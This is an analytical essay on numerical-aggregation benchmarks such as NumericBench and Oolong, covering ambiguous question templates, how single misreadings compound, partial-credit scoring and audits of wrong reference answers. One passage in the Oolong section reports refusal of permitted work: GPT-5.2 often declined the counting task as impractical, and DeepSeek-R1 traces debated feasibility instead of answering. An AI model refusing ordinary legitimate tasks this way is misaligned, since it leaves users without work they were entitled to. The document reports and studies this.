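Switching from "first" to "last" in the weather questions created a similar difficulty. Suppose the dew point on six days is 12, 8, 7, 10, 8.5 and 8 degrees, and the question is when it last dropped below 9.15. The dew point was last below 9.15 on day 6, but it last fell from above 9.15 to below it on day 5. With "first", both readings give day 2. They would differ only if the series started below the threshold.

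Units can be ambiguous in the question as well as in the data. The sample stock question is about days with a "quantity relative ratio exceeding 54%". This ratio compares the day's trading volume with its recent average, and it appears in the data as a plain number, such as 0.63. A model that reads 0.63 as 63% will include that day, but a model that compares 0.63 with 54 will exclude it. Another template uses the same ratio without a percent sign.

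#### Positions in a list

In six of the eight retrieval templates for number lists, the answer is an index, meaning a number's position in the list. Programmers usually count positions from 0, while most other people count from 1. The prompt that Li and colleagues print for lists doesn't specify which convention to use, or whether "between the indices 3 and 14" includes positions 3 and 14.

Question writers also have to decide whether repeated numbers count separately. One template asks for the index of the first occurrence of the k-th largest number. In the ten-number list from the first section (12, 7.5, −3, 40, 9.9, 7.5, 18, 9.11, 26, 5), the eighth largest number is 7.5 if repeats count and 5 if they don't. The index is 1 or 2 for 7.5 and 9 or 10 for 5, depending on whether counting starts at 0 or 1, so the question has four defensible answers.

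Whether a model loses the point for starting the indices at 0 instead of 1, or the reverse, depends on the answer options. One published item asks for the sum of the indices of the 30 smallest numbers in a list of 100. The options are 1564, 1566, 1567, 1569, 1572, 1573, 1575 and 1577, and the reference answer is 1572. Counting from 1 instead of 0 adds 30 to the sum, 1 for each index. A model that uses the other convention would therefore get 1602 if the reference answer counts from 0, or 1542 if it counts from 1. Neither number is among the options, so a model that works through the problem could notice the mismatch and switch. But the prompt tells models to give only the letter of the answer, and a model that calculated 1602 internally and took the closest option would choose 1577 and be wrong.

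Counting from 1 instead of 0 changes a single index by only 1, so the resulting wrong answer can easily be among the options. The options in the sample list question are 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 13, so each differs by 1 from another. If the right answer is 6 counting from 0, a model that finds the right number in the list but counts from 1 will choose 7 and be marked wrong. Templates that ask for the average index of a group of numbers have the same problem, because the average also shifts by 1.

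#### Counting rises

One of the summary templates reads "How many times do numbers consecutively increase for more than five times?" Consider this list:

3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 15, 4, 6, 7, 10, 11, 13, 18, 20, 21, 2

The series has an unbroken rise of six numbers, from 3 to 15, and another of nine numbers, from 4 to 21. Six rising numbers contain only five increases, so the answer depends on what "five times" refers to. It also depends on whether a long rise counts once or several times.

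| What counts | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Unbroken rises with more than five increases | 1 |
| Unbroken rises with more than five numbers | 2 |
| Every stretch of six increases, including overlapping ones | 3 |
| Every stretch of six rising numbers, including overlapping ones | 5 |

The first reading is the most literal, but it makes the question nearly pointless for short lists. A rise with more than five increases needs seven ascending numbers in a row, which seldom happens by chance. If the numbers are in random order, the answer is 0 for about 98% of lists of 100 numbers and about 84% of lists of 1,000, so a model that always answered 0 would do very well. Under the second reading, the answer is 0 for about 89% of lists of 100 but only 31% of lists of 1,000. The two readings give different answers for nearly two thirds of the longer lists.

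#### Ties and empty filters

Ties are unlikely among random decimals but common in weather data, because some attributes have a natural limit. One template asks which date had the lowest cloud cover among days with wind above a threshold. In a dry place, many of those days may have 0% cloud. Another asks for the day with the most rain among days below a certain temperature. If none of those days had any rain, they all tie at zero. A question with tied dates still has a single usable answer if only one of them is among the eight options.

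Questions with two conditions may match no days. One stock template asks for the average trading volume on days when the turnover rate (the percentage of a company's shares that changed hands) exceeded one threshold and the price change exceeded another. Suppose daily price changes range from −10% to 10%, and turnover is between 1% and 3% on every day except one, when it jumps to 15% and the price rises 4%. If each threshold is drawn evenly from the range of its data, the turnover threshold is above 3% about 86% of the time, which leaves only the 15% day. The price threshold then excludes that day in 30% of cases, so in about a quarter of draws no day qualifies and there is no average to report. If the question asked for a count instead, the answer would be 0.

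#### How much it matters

Results from stronger models limit how much ambiguous questions can have distorted scores on NumericBench. In the conference version, Li and colleagues added OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.8% on weather comparisons, so hardly any of those questions can have a reference answer that conflicts with a sensible reading. o3-mini scored 99.2% on retrieval from lists of 100 numbers. Most of those questions ask for an index, so either o3-mini used the answer key's method of counting positions or the options usually left out the answer that another method would give.

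DeepSeek-R1 scored only 86.4% on those short lists, even though it had almost no trouble with weather records more than twenty times as long. It may have counted from the wrong starting number in some cases, or it may have lost count, since a list has no dates or labels to mark each position. Rerunning the questions with the added sentence "the first number has index 0" (or 1, whichever matches the answer key) would show which explanation is right.

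Benchmark makers who use templates can find most of these problems before release. A program can calculate each question's answer under every plausible reading and keep only the questions whose answer never changes. It can also discard questions with tied answers or filters that match no data. Index questions always fail the first check because counting from 0 and from 1 gives different answers, so their prompts have to state the convention.

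## How one misread value spoils an answer

A model can understand a clear question and still get it wrong because it misread one number. Aggregate questions are the most exposed, since they depend on many values at once. Suppose a model reads each value correctly with probability p, the readings are independent, and the answer needs all n values. The chance of a right answer is then

P(right) = p<sup>n</sup>

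With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this gives 37%. A model that misreads 1% of values would get the total of 100 values wrong about 63% of the time.

| Values read correctly | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 2% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Doubling the number of values a question uses squares the accuracy, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. To correctly answer 90% of questions that each use 400 values, a model can misread only about one value in 3,800.

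Questions often require more readings than they appear to. NumericBench includes a question about how many days a share closed above its opening price. The shorter stock series covers about 90 days, each with two prices to read, for a total of about 180 readings. If all of them had to be right, a model with 99% accuracy per reading would succeed 16% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would succeed 84% of the time.

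### Where the formula goes wrong

Misreadings aren't really independent, because a model that skips a row may misalign the next several readings too. Suppose such a slip starts at one value in a thousand and spoils ten values in a row. The model then misreads about 1% of values overall, but it gets through 100 values without a slip about 90% of the time, instead of the 37% the formula gives. Items also differ in difficulty. If a model reads perfectly in half of all items and misreads 2% of values in the other half, it still misreads 1% on average, but it answers 57% of 100-value questions correctly. In both cases, applying the formula to the average error rate underestimates how often the model answers correctly.

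Length has the opposite effect, because p tends to fall as the context grows. Shan and colleagues use the same formula for models that reason before counting. If a model misses each of N records with probability γ, it counts correctly with probability (1 − γ)<sup>N</sup>. In their tests, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, counted five records correctly in 29 of 30 passages of 1,000 tokens but in only 21 of 30 passages of 20,000 tokens. Under the formula, these results imply that γ rose from roughly 0.7% to 7%. Thirty passages are too few for exact figures, but the direction is clear. At 7%, the model would count twenty records correctly about a quarter of the time.

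The formula doesn't describe models that answer without reasoning. Their median accuracy on short passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. If the error rate per record were constant, 30% accuracy with ten records would imply 70% with three and 9% with twenty. These models seem to estimate a total instead of counting, and the estimate becomes less precise as the total grows. In two of them, the internal states for neighbouring counts, such as eight and nine, were closer together at larger counts.

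Finally, errors can cancel. If a model wrongly includes one day in a count and wrongly leaves out another, the total is still right. A model that misjudges 1% of days, half in each direction, would get a count over 100 days right about 47% of the time and a count over 400 days right about 21% of the time. If all its errors were missed days, those figures would be about 37% and 2%.

### Which misreadings change the answer

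Not every operation needs every value. Take a share that closes at these prices on ten successive days:

9.4, 9.7, 9.9, 10.2, 10.6, 10.1, 9.8, 10.3, 10.9, 10.4

The table gives the answers to six questions about this series, first with every price read correctly and then with one price misread. Changed answers are in bold.

| Reading | Average | Days above 10 | Day of highest price | First day above 10 | Runs of three or more rises | Day numbers of the three highest prices, added up |
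| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 10.13 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Day 1: 9.4 as 9.6 | **10.15** | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Day 3: 9.9 as 10.1 | **10.15** | **7** | 9 | **3** | 1 | 24 |
| Day 4: 10.2 as 9.2 | **10.03** | **5** | 9 | **5** | **0** | 24 |
| Day 8: 10.3 as 10.8 | **10.18** | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | **22** |
| Day 9: 10.9 as 10.2 | **10.06** | 6 | **5** | 4 | 1 | **23** |

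Every misreading changes a sum or an average, though the change in an average is smaller the longer the series. Misreading one temperature by a degree moves the average of 80 days by only 0.0125 degrees. Whether that leads to a wrong answer depends on how close together the answer options are, and in NumericBench they can be very close. One published item asks for the largest sum of three consecutive numbers in a list. The options are all around 21,502, and two of them differ by less than 0.01.

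When a question asks how many values exceed a threshold, a misread value changes the count only if it ends up on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is 20 degrees, reading 35 as 33 leaves the count unchanged, but reading it as 3.5 lowers the count by one. Such questions are therefore harder when many values lie near the threshold than when the threshold is near the extremes of the data, where a small misreading can affect few values.

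The maximum is less sensitive to misreading. It changes only if the model misreads the highest value or reads another value as higher. The date when a price first crosses a threshold depends only on the values up to and including that date. If the price crosses on day 4 of 300, misreading the last 296 days doesn't change the answer.

A run of rising days depends on whether each day's price is higher than the previous day's. Share prices often move by only about one percent a day, so even a small misreading can turn a rise into a fall. The effect on a count of runs of at least three rises depends on the run's length and where it is broken. Breaking a run of three removes it from the count, breaking a run of seven in the middle creates two runs, and breaking a run of five anywhere but in the middle leaves the count unchanged.

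To compute an index sum, such as the sum of the positions of the 30 smallest numbers in a list of 100, a model must pick the right 30 and know the exact position of each. If it swaps a number just inside the group for one just outside, the sum changes by the distance between their positions, which is 33 places on average in a random list. Miscounting one position by one changes the sum by one, and the answer options for the published example included both 1573 and the reference answer, 1572.

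#### What the answer options give away

Multiple choice can also reduce the number of values a model needs. If a question asks when the close first reached 61.76 yuan and offers eight dates, the model can check the price on only those days and pick the earliest that qualifies. At 99% accuracy per reading, it would read all eight prices correctly 92% of the time, compared with 22% for all 150 days. The same shortcut works for questions about the highest or lowest value under a condition. It doesn't work for counts and averages, because an option such as "47" doesn't identify which days to check.

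### Wrong labels in the answer key

The same arithmetic applies to the reference answers. When a benchmark asks how many of 200 text messages are spam, its makers get the answer by counting existing labels. If 0.5% of those labels are wrong, the chance that a set of 200 contains at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or 63%. The errors could thus affect most of the answer key, though they would hardly matter if each label were its own test question.

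Whether a wrong label spoils the answer depends on the question. One wrong label changes the number of spam messages by one, but it rarely changes which of two labels is more common, and two wrong labels may cancel each other out.

Bertsch and colleagues built Oolong-synth, the synthetic half of their benchmark Oolong, from ten such labelled collections, including text messages, film reviews, news headlines and questions from Yahoo Answers. They screened the labels for this reason. They had two fairly modest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label every example, and removed any example that both models labelled differently from the collection. This removed between 0% and 0.635% of each collection, with the text messages losing the most. If all the removed messages had wrong labels, then without this screening 58% of the benchmark's 8,000-token sets of text messages, which hold about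 135 messages each, would have contained at least one wrong label.

Many of the discarded labels are plainly wrong. The app review collection labels the review "Kill Me" as positive, and the news collection labels a report about a crematory operator's prison sentence as business. Other discarded labels are correct, but the examples are hard to classify. Most of the discarded text messages, for instance, were sexual messages that the collection correctly labels as not spam.

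The screen misses a wrong label if even one of the two models agrees with it. If each model labels 95% of examples correctly and their errors are independent, the screen catches about 90% of the wrong labels. If 0.5% of labels were wrong at first, 0.05% would still be wrong after screening, enough to affect 10% of answer keys that count 200 labels and 63% of those that count 2,000. Some doubtful labels did get through. For example, a headline about vending machines that sell healthier snacks as companies develop new markets kept the label "Sci/Tech", though "Business" seems at least as good.

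In a separate experiment, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the benchmark's own label next to every example, so that they only had to find and count labels. Scores rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points. If wrong or debatable labels had spoiled many answers, the scores should have risen more, which suggests that most of the lost points come from counting. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that miscounts anyway gains little from better labels.

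### NumericBench's results in early 2025

Li and colleagues tested ten models on the nine combinations of dataset and ability, plus number sequences. Each combination has 1,000 questions, and the number sequence task has 500. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Best of the ten models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval, lists | 41.7 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
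| Retrieval, stocks | 37.5 | 47.5 | 26.8 | 47.5 |
| Retrieval, weather | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 24.9 |
| Comparison, lists | 30.6 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 31.5 |
| Comparison, stocks | 33.0 | 22.5 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| Comparison, weather | 64.2 | 35.8 | 29.8 | 64.2 |
| Summary, lists | 11.6 | 21.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Summary, stocks | 17.4 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| Summary, weather | 16.5 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| Number sequences | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 | 19.0 |

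Averaged over the ten models, scores were lowest on the summary questions about stock and weather data, at about 15% each. None of the ten got above 19% on either set, and some fell below chance. Nine of the ten did better on weather comparisons than on weather summaries, although the data are the same length. This fits the arithmetic above, since a comparison question with eight dates to choose from needs far fewer readings than a count. (The low weather retrieval scores probably have another cause, because the questions themselves may have been faulty.)

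A score near chance doesn't show whether a model reads numbers poorly or reads nearly all of them correctly. A model that works out a share a of the answers and guesses the rest scores a + (1 − a)/8, so GPT-4o's 17.4% on stock summaries corresponds to working out about 5.6% of the answers. A model that read 98.4% of the prices correctly would work out about the same share if each question needed 180 correct readings. However, the models had to reply with only a letter, so they were probably estimating totals in one step, which the formula doesn't cover.

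The three students who took the test got every summary question right. This is hard to explain, because a careful person who misread only one price in a thousand would still get about one in six questions wrong if each required 180 readings. Either the students sorted the data with software or they answered very few questions, and in both cases their 100% score doesn't measure unaided human reading.

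#### Short and long contexts

Models generally scored lower on the long half of each set, in which the lists are ten times as long as in the short half and the stock and weather series twice as long. The formula predicts that doubling the data lowers an accuracy of 90% to 81% and one of 50% to 25%, but hardly changes a score that is already at the chance level. The summary scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of length, because most of them were already near chance.

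The long stock and weather items exceeded Qwen2.5-72B's input limit, so its scores on those sets come only from the short half, including the best result on stock summaries, 18.8%.

#### Counting numbers in a string

In the number recognition task, a model counts the separate numbers in a string, with no answer options to choose from. Li and colleagues generated 500 strings of each length.

| Characters in the string | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GLM-4-Long | Qwen2.5-72B |
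| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

If each doubling of the length squared the accuracy, GPT-4o's accuracy would have fallen from 18.2% at 50 characters to 3.3% at 100 and 0.1% at 200. Instead it levelled off at about 4%, presumably because a guess near the right number is sometimes exactly right.

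If the strings are random, the counts cluster around a typical value. A string of 200 characters would contain about 27 numbers if each character were drawn evenly from the upper- and lowercase letters and the ten digits, and about 50 if letters and digits were drawn equally often. Under either assumption, a program that always answered with the most common count would be right roughly 20% of the time at 50 characters and 10% at 200. Every model in the table scored below that. Random misreadings alone would be unlikely to push a model below a constant guess, so these models probably counted consistently too high or too low.

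### Oolong

Oolong is a better test of how aggregation changes with length, because it varies the length over a wide range and asks the same kinds of question throughout. In Oolong-synth, each context is a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user ID but without its label. The model has to judge every text, for example as spam or not spam, and then answer one of three kinds of question:

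- Counting questions ask how many texts have a certain label, which label is most common, or whether one label is more common than another.
- User questions restrict this to certain people, such as which user sent the most spam.
- Timeline questions ask about changes, such as the first month in which one label occurred more often than another.

Timeline questions were consistently the hardest. The lengths run from 1,000 tokens to 4 million in powers of two, with 400 test questions at each length. These are some of the scores:

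| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

The number of texts grows sixteenfold from 8K to 128K tokens. If every question needed every text, GPT-5's accuracy would fall from 86% to about 8%, but it fell only to 46%. One reason is that many questions tolerate errors. A model can mislabel dozens of texts and still name the most common label correctly. The scoring rule also helps explain the smaller drop.

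#### Partial credit

Bertsch and colleagues score numerical answers as 0.75<sup>|y − ŷ|</sup>, where y is the reference answer and ŷ is the model's. A count that is off by one scores 0.75, off by two 0.56, off by five 0.24 and off by ten 0.06. All other answers, such as labels, dates and user IDs, must match exactly.

The rule has a simple effect on the formula. If a model misses each of n texts independently with probability 1 − p, and every miss lowers the count by one, the expected score is

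(p + 0.75(1 − p))<sup>n</sup> = (1 − (1 − p)/4)<sup>n</sup>

Partial credit raises the expected score to what exact-match scoring would give if the error rate were a quarter as large. With 100 items and 99% accuracy on each, the expected score is 78% instead of 37%. A 128K-token set of text messages contains about 2,200 messages. If all of them were relevant, a model that missed one in a thousand would get the exact count only 11% of the time, but its expected score would be 58%.

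#### Running out of output and refusing

Some models lost most of their points because they never reached an answer. DeepSeek-R1 tried to label the texts one by one. Among 2,400 of its reasoning traces, 56.3% contained no answer and 75.7% broke off mid-sentence. About a quarter included debate over whether the task was feasible. The model did reasonably well on real conversation transcripts, where far fewer lines matter to each question.

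Google's Gemini models also hit their output limits. With inputs of 256K tokens, a quarter of the length it accepts, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of questions, and Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45%. Google's interface returns no text when a model reaches the limit while reasoning, so the models scored zero on those questions. For other models, Bertsch and colleagues could grade the last provisional answer in the unfinished reasoning. Part of the difference in scores between companies' models may therefore come from the companies' software.

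GPT-5.2 often refused the task as impractical. At 256K tokens it attempted only 32% of questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 therefore scored lower overall, and its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted may have come from picking easier ones.

Labelling everything in writing is the safest method, but it uses many tokens. At 20 tokens per message, working through 2,200 text messages takes 44,000 tokens. Calculation takes more. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports that frontier models use too many reasoning tokens even for basic sums, partly because they split single numbers into several tokens. It proposes representing any number as one token. More reasoning doesn't always help either. For GPT-5 nano, a small model, the high reasoning setting beat the low one only up to about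 64K tokens.

#### Real transcripts

The other half of the benchmark, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had already counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one event. In one excerpt, players call out a dozen or more numbers but make only seven rolls. In another, a player repeats a roll after a mistake about the rules, and the two attempts count as one.

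When Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 look up passages in up to five steps and run code, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read one or two whole episodes. Search is good at finding a few relevant lines, but an accurate count requires finding all of them.

### Newer models and tools

Stronger models score higher, but their accuracy still falls as the input gets longer. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on newly generated Oolong-synth questions at a medium reasoning setting. It scored 72% at 10,000 tokens, 60% at 40,000 and 48% at 320,000. Random guessing would have scored between 16% and 23%. Each score is based on only 30 questions, so a ten-point gap between two lengths means little, but the overall drop is probably real.

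Sandlund also trained a much smaller model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, to split a document into pieces, hand them to copies of itself and add up the partial counts. No copy could hold more than 8,000 tokens at a time, yet from 40,000 tokens on the system roughly matched GPT-5.4. Its score still fell from 61% to 47% as documents got longer, which Sandlund attributes to accumulating errors in labelling and merging. The system's accuracy also depended heavily on the operation. On RULER, an older long-text benchmark, it found planted facts every time, even in 320,000 tokens, but its score for identifying the most common words in a text fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000.

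*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in July 2026, got 64% on 50 Oolong-synth questions of 128K tokens when it read the text directly. With four different sets of tools, it scored between 70% and 86%. The best of these, mini-swe-agent, lets a model run commands on a file. It was also the cheapest, at $0.22 per question compared with $0.69 for direct reading. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites a similar gap for GPT-5, which scored 59% when given the full text and 72% as a coding agent, on documents of up to 4 million tokens.

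Code suits the arithmetic because a program adds up 2,000 labels without error, so only the labelling can go wrong. But a tool helps only if the model uses it this way. In one of Pham and colleagues' own tasks, a model must name exactly the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the others. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44% of the time by reading directly and 100% of the time with mini-swe-agent, where it put the facts in a table and checked them with a script. With another tool set, OpenCode, it often reread the memos instead and succeeded 10% of the time.

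### Is all-or-nothing scoring fair?

All-or-nothing scoring makes results depend heavily on the length of the data, which the benchmark's designers choose. A model that reads 99% of values correctly would answer about 90% of questions correctly if each needed ten values, but only about 2% if each needed 400. Steady progress in reading values can also look like a sudden leap in the score. As the share of values read correctly rises from 95% to 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.9%, accuracy on questions that need 100 values rises from 0.6% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 90%. A low score can also come from a model that makes few mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's 44% on the memos is what we would expect from a model that spots each contradictory memo 95% of the time and never flags a consistent one.

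Requiring an exact answer makes sense because the person asking usually needs one. Someone who needs the number of days on which a price limit was breached can't use a total that is probably a bit off, and can't tell from the total whether it is off. A spreadsheet gets the count right every time, so it is reasonable to expect an exact count. For many questions, a close answer also has no value. If a share first reached a price on 4 March, 5 March is wrong, and a model that finds 14 of the 15 memos has still missed one.

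Partial credit also distorts scores. Oolong's rule gives an answer that is off by five the same score whether the true count is 10 or 2,000, although the first answer is useless and the second is close enough for most purposes. The rule also gives credit for a decent estimate, so a model can score points without reading most of the texts.

Exact scoring seems better suited to testing whether a model can be trusted with a count than to measuring how well it reads numbers. NumericBench mostly uses its scores to argue that models lack basic numerical abilities, and a summary score near chance is poor evidence for that. Li and colleagues could have tested the claim more directly by asking the same question about 10, 30, 100 and 300 days. If accuracy falls roughly as p<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance of reading one value correctly and n is the number of days, the curve gives an estimate of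 p. A model that already fails at 10 days has a different problem from one that fails only at 300.

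## Where reference answers come from and how often they are wrong

A model that reads every value correctly is still marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Benchmark makers get reference answers by running a program on the data, asking people to work them out, or having a language model draft them for people to check. Each method tends to produce different mistakes.

Li and colleagues write that they "manually label the answer" to each question about lists, stocks and weather, but they probably used software. The published question about the largest sum of three consecutive numbers has options with ten decimal places, such as 21501.9737231253, which nobody would work out on paper. "Manually" may mean that somebody ran a script or a spreadsheet formula for each template and copied the results. If somebody did count by eye the days on which a share closed above its opening price, some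 of those counts would be wrong, however careful the person was.

### Typical errors of code, people and models

When a program generates reference answers, it repeats its mistakes. If it treats a day exactly at the threshold as above it, every question from that template has the same fault, even though the arithmetic looks correct. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 200 questions from each of three logic sets whose questions and answers come from programs. They found nothing wrong in two of the sets. In the third, which lists things such as fruit, vegetables or furniture and asks how many there are, they discarded nine questions but found no wrong counts that they could simply correct. They don't give reasons for discarding the nine. My guess is that the categories were the problem, since somebody has to decide what counts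 as a vegetable before a program can count them.

People who write reference answers make scattered mistakes, and their numbers are often off by one. In one DROP passage, a battle ends on 29 September and three prisoners die on 10 October. The reference answer for the number of days between the two events is 12 instead of 11. Another question asks how many days a trade fair lasted that ran from 17 to 22 November. The reference answer is 5, but the fair was open on six days. SVAMP, a set of school word problems made by altering older ones, contains a different kind of error. One problem says that someone has 14 bags holding 28 cookies in total and asks how many bags there are. The reference answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag, which looks like the answer to an earlier version of the question.

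Language models write plausible answers, and the best figures on how often those answers are wrong come from *FinMMDocR*, a benchmark about long financial reports. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each draft the annotations. Two finance students compared the drafts, picked one and corrected it, and an expert settled disagreements. They discarded 159 of 759 questions and changed 494 of the remaining 600. Most of these changes don't indicate a wrong answer, because 451 of them concerned the page numbers listed as evidence. They revised the worked solution in 80 cases and the question in 36. If every discarded question also had a faulty question or solution, about a third of the drafts were unusable as written.

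Checking doesn't remove every error of this kind, because reviewers who see a plausible draft may accept its reading of the question. The two models that drafted the answers were also tested on the finished benchmark, and they ranked first and second among the models given the reports as text. They may simply have been the best models, but a benchmark maker can avoid this doubt by testing models that had no part in writing the answer key.

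*MathClean* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the mistakes in wrong answers to synthetic maths problems. Faulty logic accounted for 52%, calculation errors for 38%, and unclear or incomplete wording for 10%, so rechecking only the calculations would miss about six in ten. In medicine, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations whose makers used a language model to help produce the answers. Some reference answers used the wrong value from the patient's record, some combined the right values wrongly, and some were for questions that could not be answered from the record. The paper proposes keeping the unanswerable questions and changing their reference answer to "N/A", so that a model earns credit for declining.

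### What the audits found

Vendrow and colleagues audited fifteen older benchmarks on which models already did well. They sampled questions at random from the larger sets, gave each question to several of the strongest models of January 2025, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong according to the key. If only the reference answer was wrong, they corrected it. They removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several reasonable answers. These are the results for the sets that involve numbers or tables:

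| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Answer corrected | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 18.8% |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 15.0% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10.0% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9.0% |
| Object counting | 200 | 9 | 0 | 4.5% |
| MultiArith (short word problems) | 174 | 3 | 3 | 3.4% |
| High-school maths from MMLU | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% |

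The introduction to the same paper puts the error rate of GSM8K at 5%, but the counts give 9%, and a later study that used the group's labels for 997 questions found 8.8%. Nearly all of these errors are in the questions. One GSM8K problem gives the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. In another, the number of fish two people caught depends on whether a starfish counts as a fish.

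Dua and colleagues checked DROP's development and test questions and removed only 0.7% of them as invalid, but Vendrow and colleagues later rejected 16% of their DROP sample. The rates differ partly because Vendrow and colleagues applied a stricter standard, which also excluded questions so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers.

The counts are a lower bound. If every model agrees with a wrong key, or reads an ambiguous question the way its writer did, nobody inspects the question. The counts also depend on which questions reviewers judge ambiguous. Reviewers kept a GSM8K problem about Sylvie, whose company pays $600 a month and raises salaries by 10% of the starting salary every year for staff who have stayed five years. She has just completed five years, and the question asks for her annual salary after three more. The reference answer, $9,360, assumes three raises.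 Six models answered $10,080, which is right if she also gets a raise for completing the fifth year. Vendrow and colleagues count those six answers as model failures, but I think the question is ambiguous.

Financial benchmarks have more faults, though the reviewers there also looked for more. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, went through 1,330 questions from four public sets and updated 208 of them, or 15.6%. They describe five kinds of fault:

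- questions that can't be solved with the information given
- ambiguous wording
- worked solutions that skip steps
- wrong answers
- scoring rules that are too loose

For example, a question about "the range of" some values is ambiguous because the answer could be 70.18–81.05 or the difference between them, 10.87. Of the 208 updates, 95 corrected an answer and 113 clarified a question. The share of questions updated ranged from 10% in CodeTAT-QA to 30% in FinanceMath. In CodeFinQA, which derives from FinQA, it was 14%, and about half of those updates corrected wrong answers.

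A review of FinQA itself gives a much lower figure. In *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025) built a system that answered 75.3% of FinQA's test questions correctly, then examined 100 of its errors. They attributed 7 to the reference answer or the question, 9 to failure to find the right facts, and 84 to faulty logic. Since the system missed about a quarter of the questions, 7% of its errors corresponds to about 1.7% of the test set, compared with the 14% that needed updating in CodeFinQA.

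Some of that gap depends on whether the reviewer blames the model or the benchmark. One FinQA question asks for the variation in a company's lease obligations, which fell from $148 million in 2011 to $124 million in 2012. The system answered −24 and the reference answer is 24. Khatuya and colleagues list this as a logical error by the model, but a reviewer looking for ambiguous questions would probably have flagged the question. Anyone who examines only a system's errors also misses wrong reference answers that the system happens to match.

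#### Counts are the hardest to audit

A reviewer can check the answer to a lookup question by finding one cell, but checking a count means repeating it, and the reviewer can make a mistake too. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents. Its reviewers fully audited the questions that ask for a lookup, a comparison or a derived value, but not those that ask for a count or a full list. In about 95 of the counting and listing questions, a capable system disagreed with the key and the reviewers couldn't prove the key wrong, so they documented the disagreement and kept the answer. They don't estimate an overall error rate, because they looked mainly at questions that one system had answered confidently and got no credit for.

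This is a serious problem for counts of events in a transcript or charts in a report, but less of a problem for NumericBench, where a program can repeat any count in a fraction of a second.

#### Corrections can be wrong too

Audits of reference answers can introduce mistakes of their own. *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, a post by dardem on the page of the multilingual maths benchmark PolyMath, proposes new answers to three problems. One describes a neighbourhood with 60 dogs, two cats for every dog, and twelve fewer rabbits than cats and dogs together. The total is 60 + 120 + 168 = 348 pets, which is the original answer, so the proposed correction to 195 is wrong. In another problem, the right answer depends on whether a formula raises *a* to the power *a* or to the power *abc*. Only the correction to the third, about distances on the surface of a cube, is clearly right.

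Professional audits are more accurate but still contain errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their MMLU questions with an earlier revision by 14 experts. The two versions agreed on all but one question, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Flagging suspect questions from response patterns

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use existing model results to find suspect questions. They start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong. If the total score measures a single ability, models with high totals should get any given question right more often than models with low totals, so success on each question should correlate positively with the total score.

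A wrong key reverses this. Suppose the right option is C but the key lists B. The five best of ten models choose C and get no credit, while two of the five weakest guess B and get credit. Success on this question is then associated with a low total, so the correlation is negative. Truong and colleagues use this measure and two others based on how well success on one question correlates with success on the rest. Experts then review the questions that look most suspicious.

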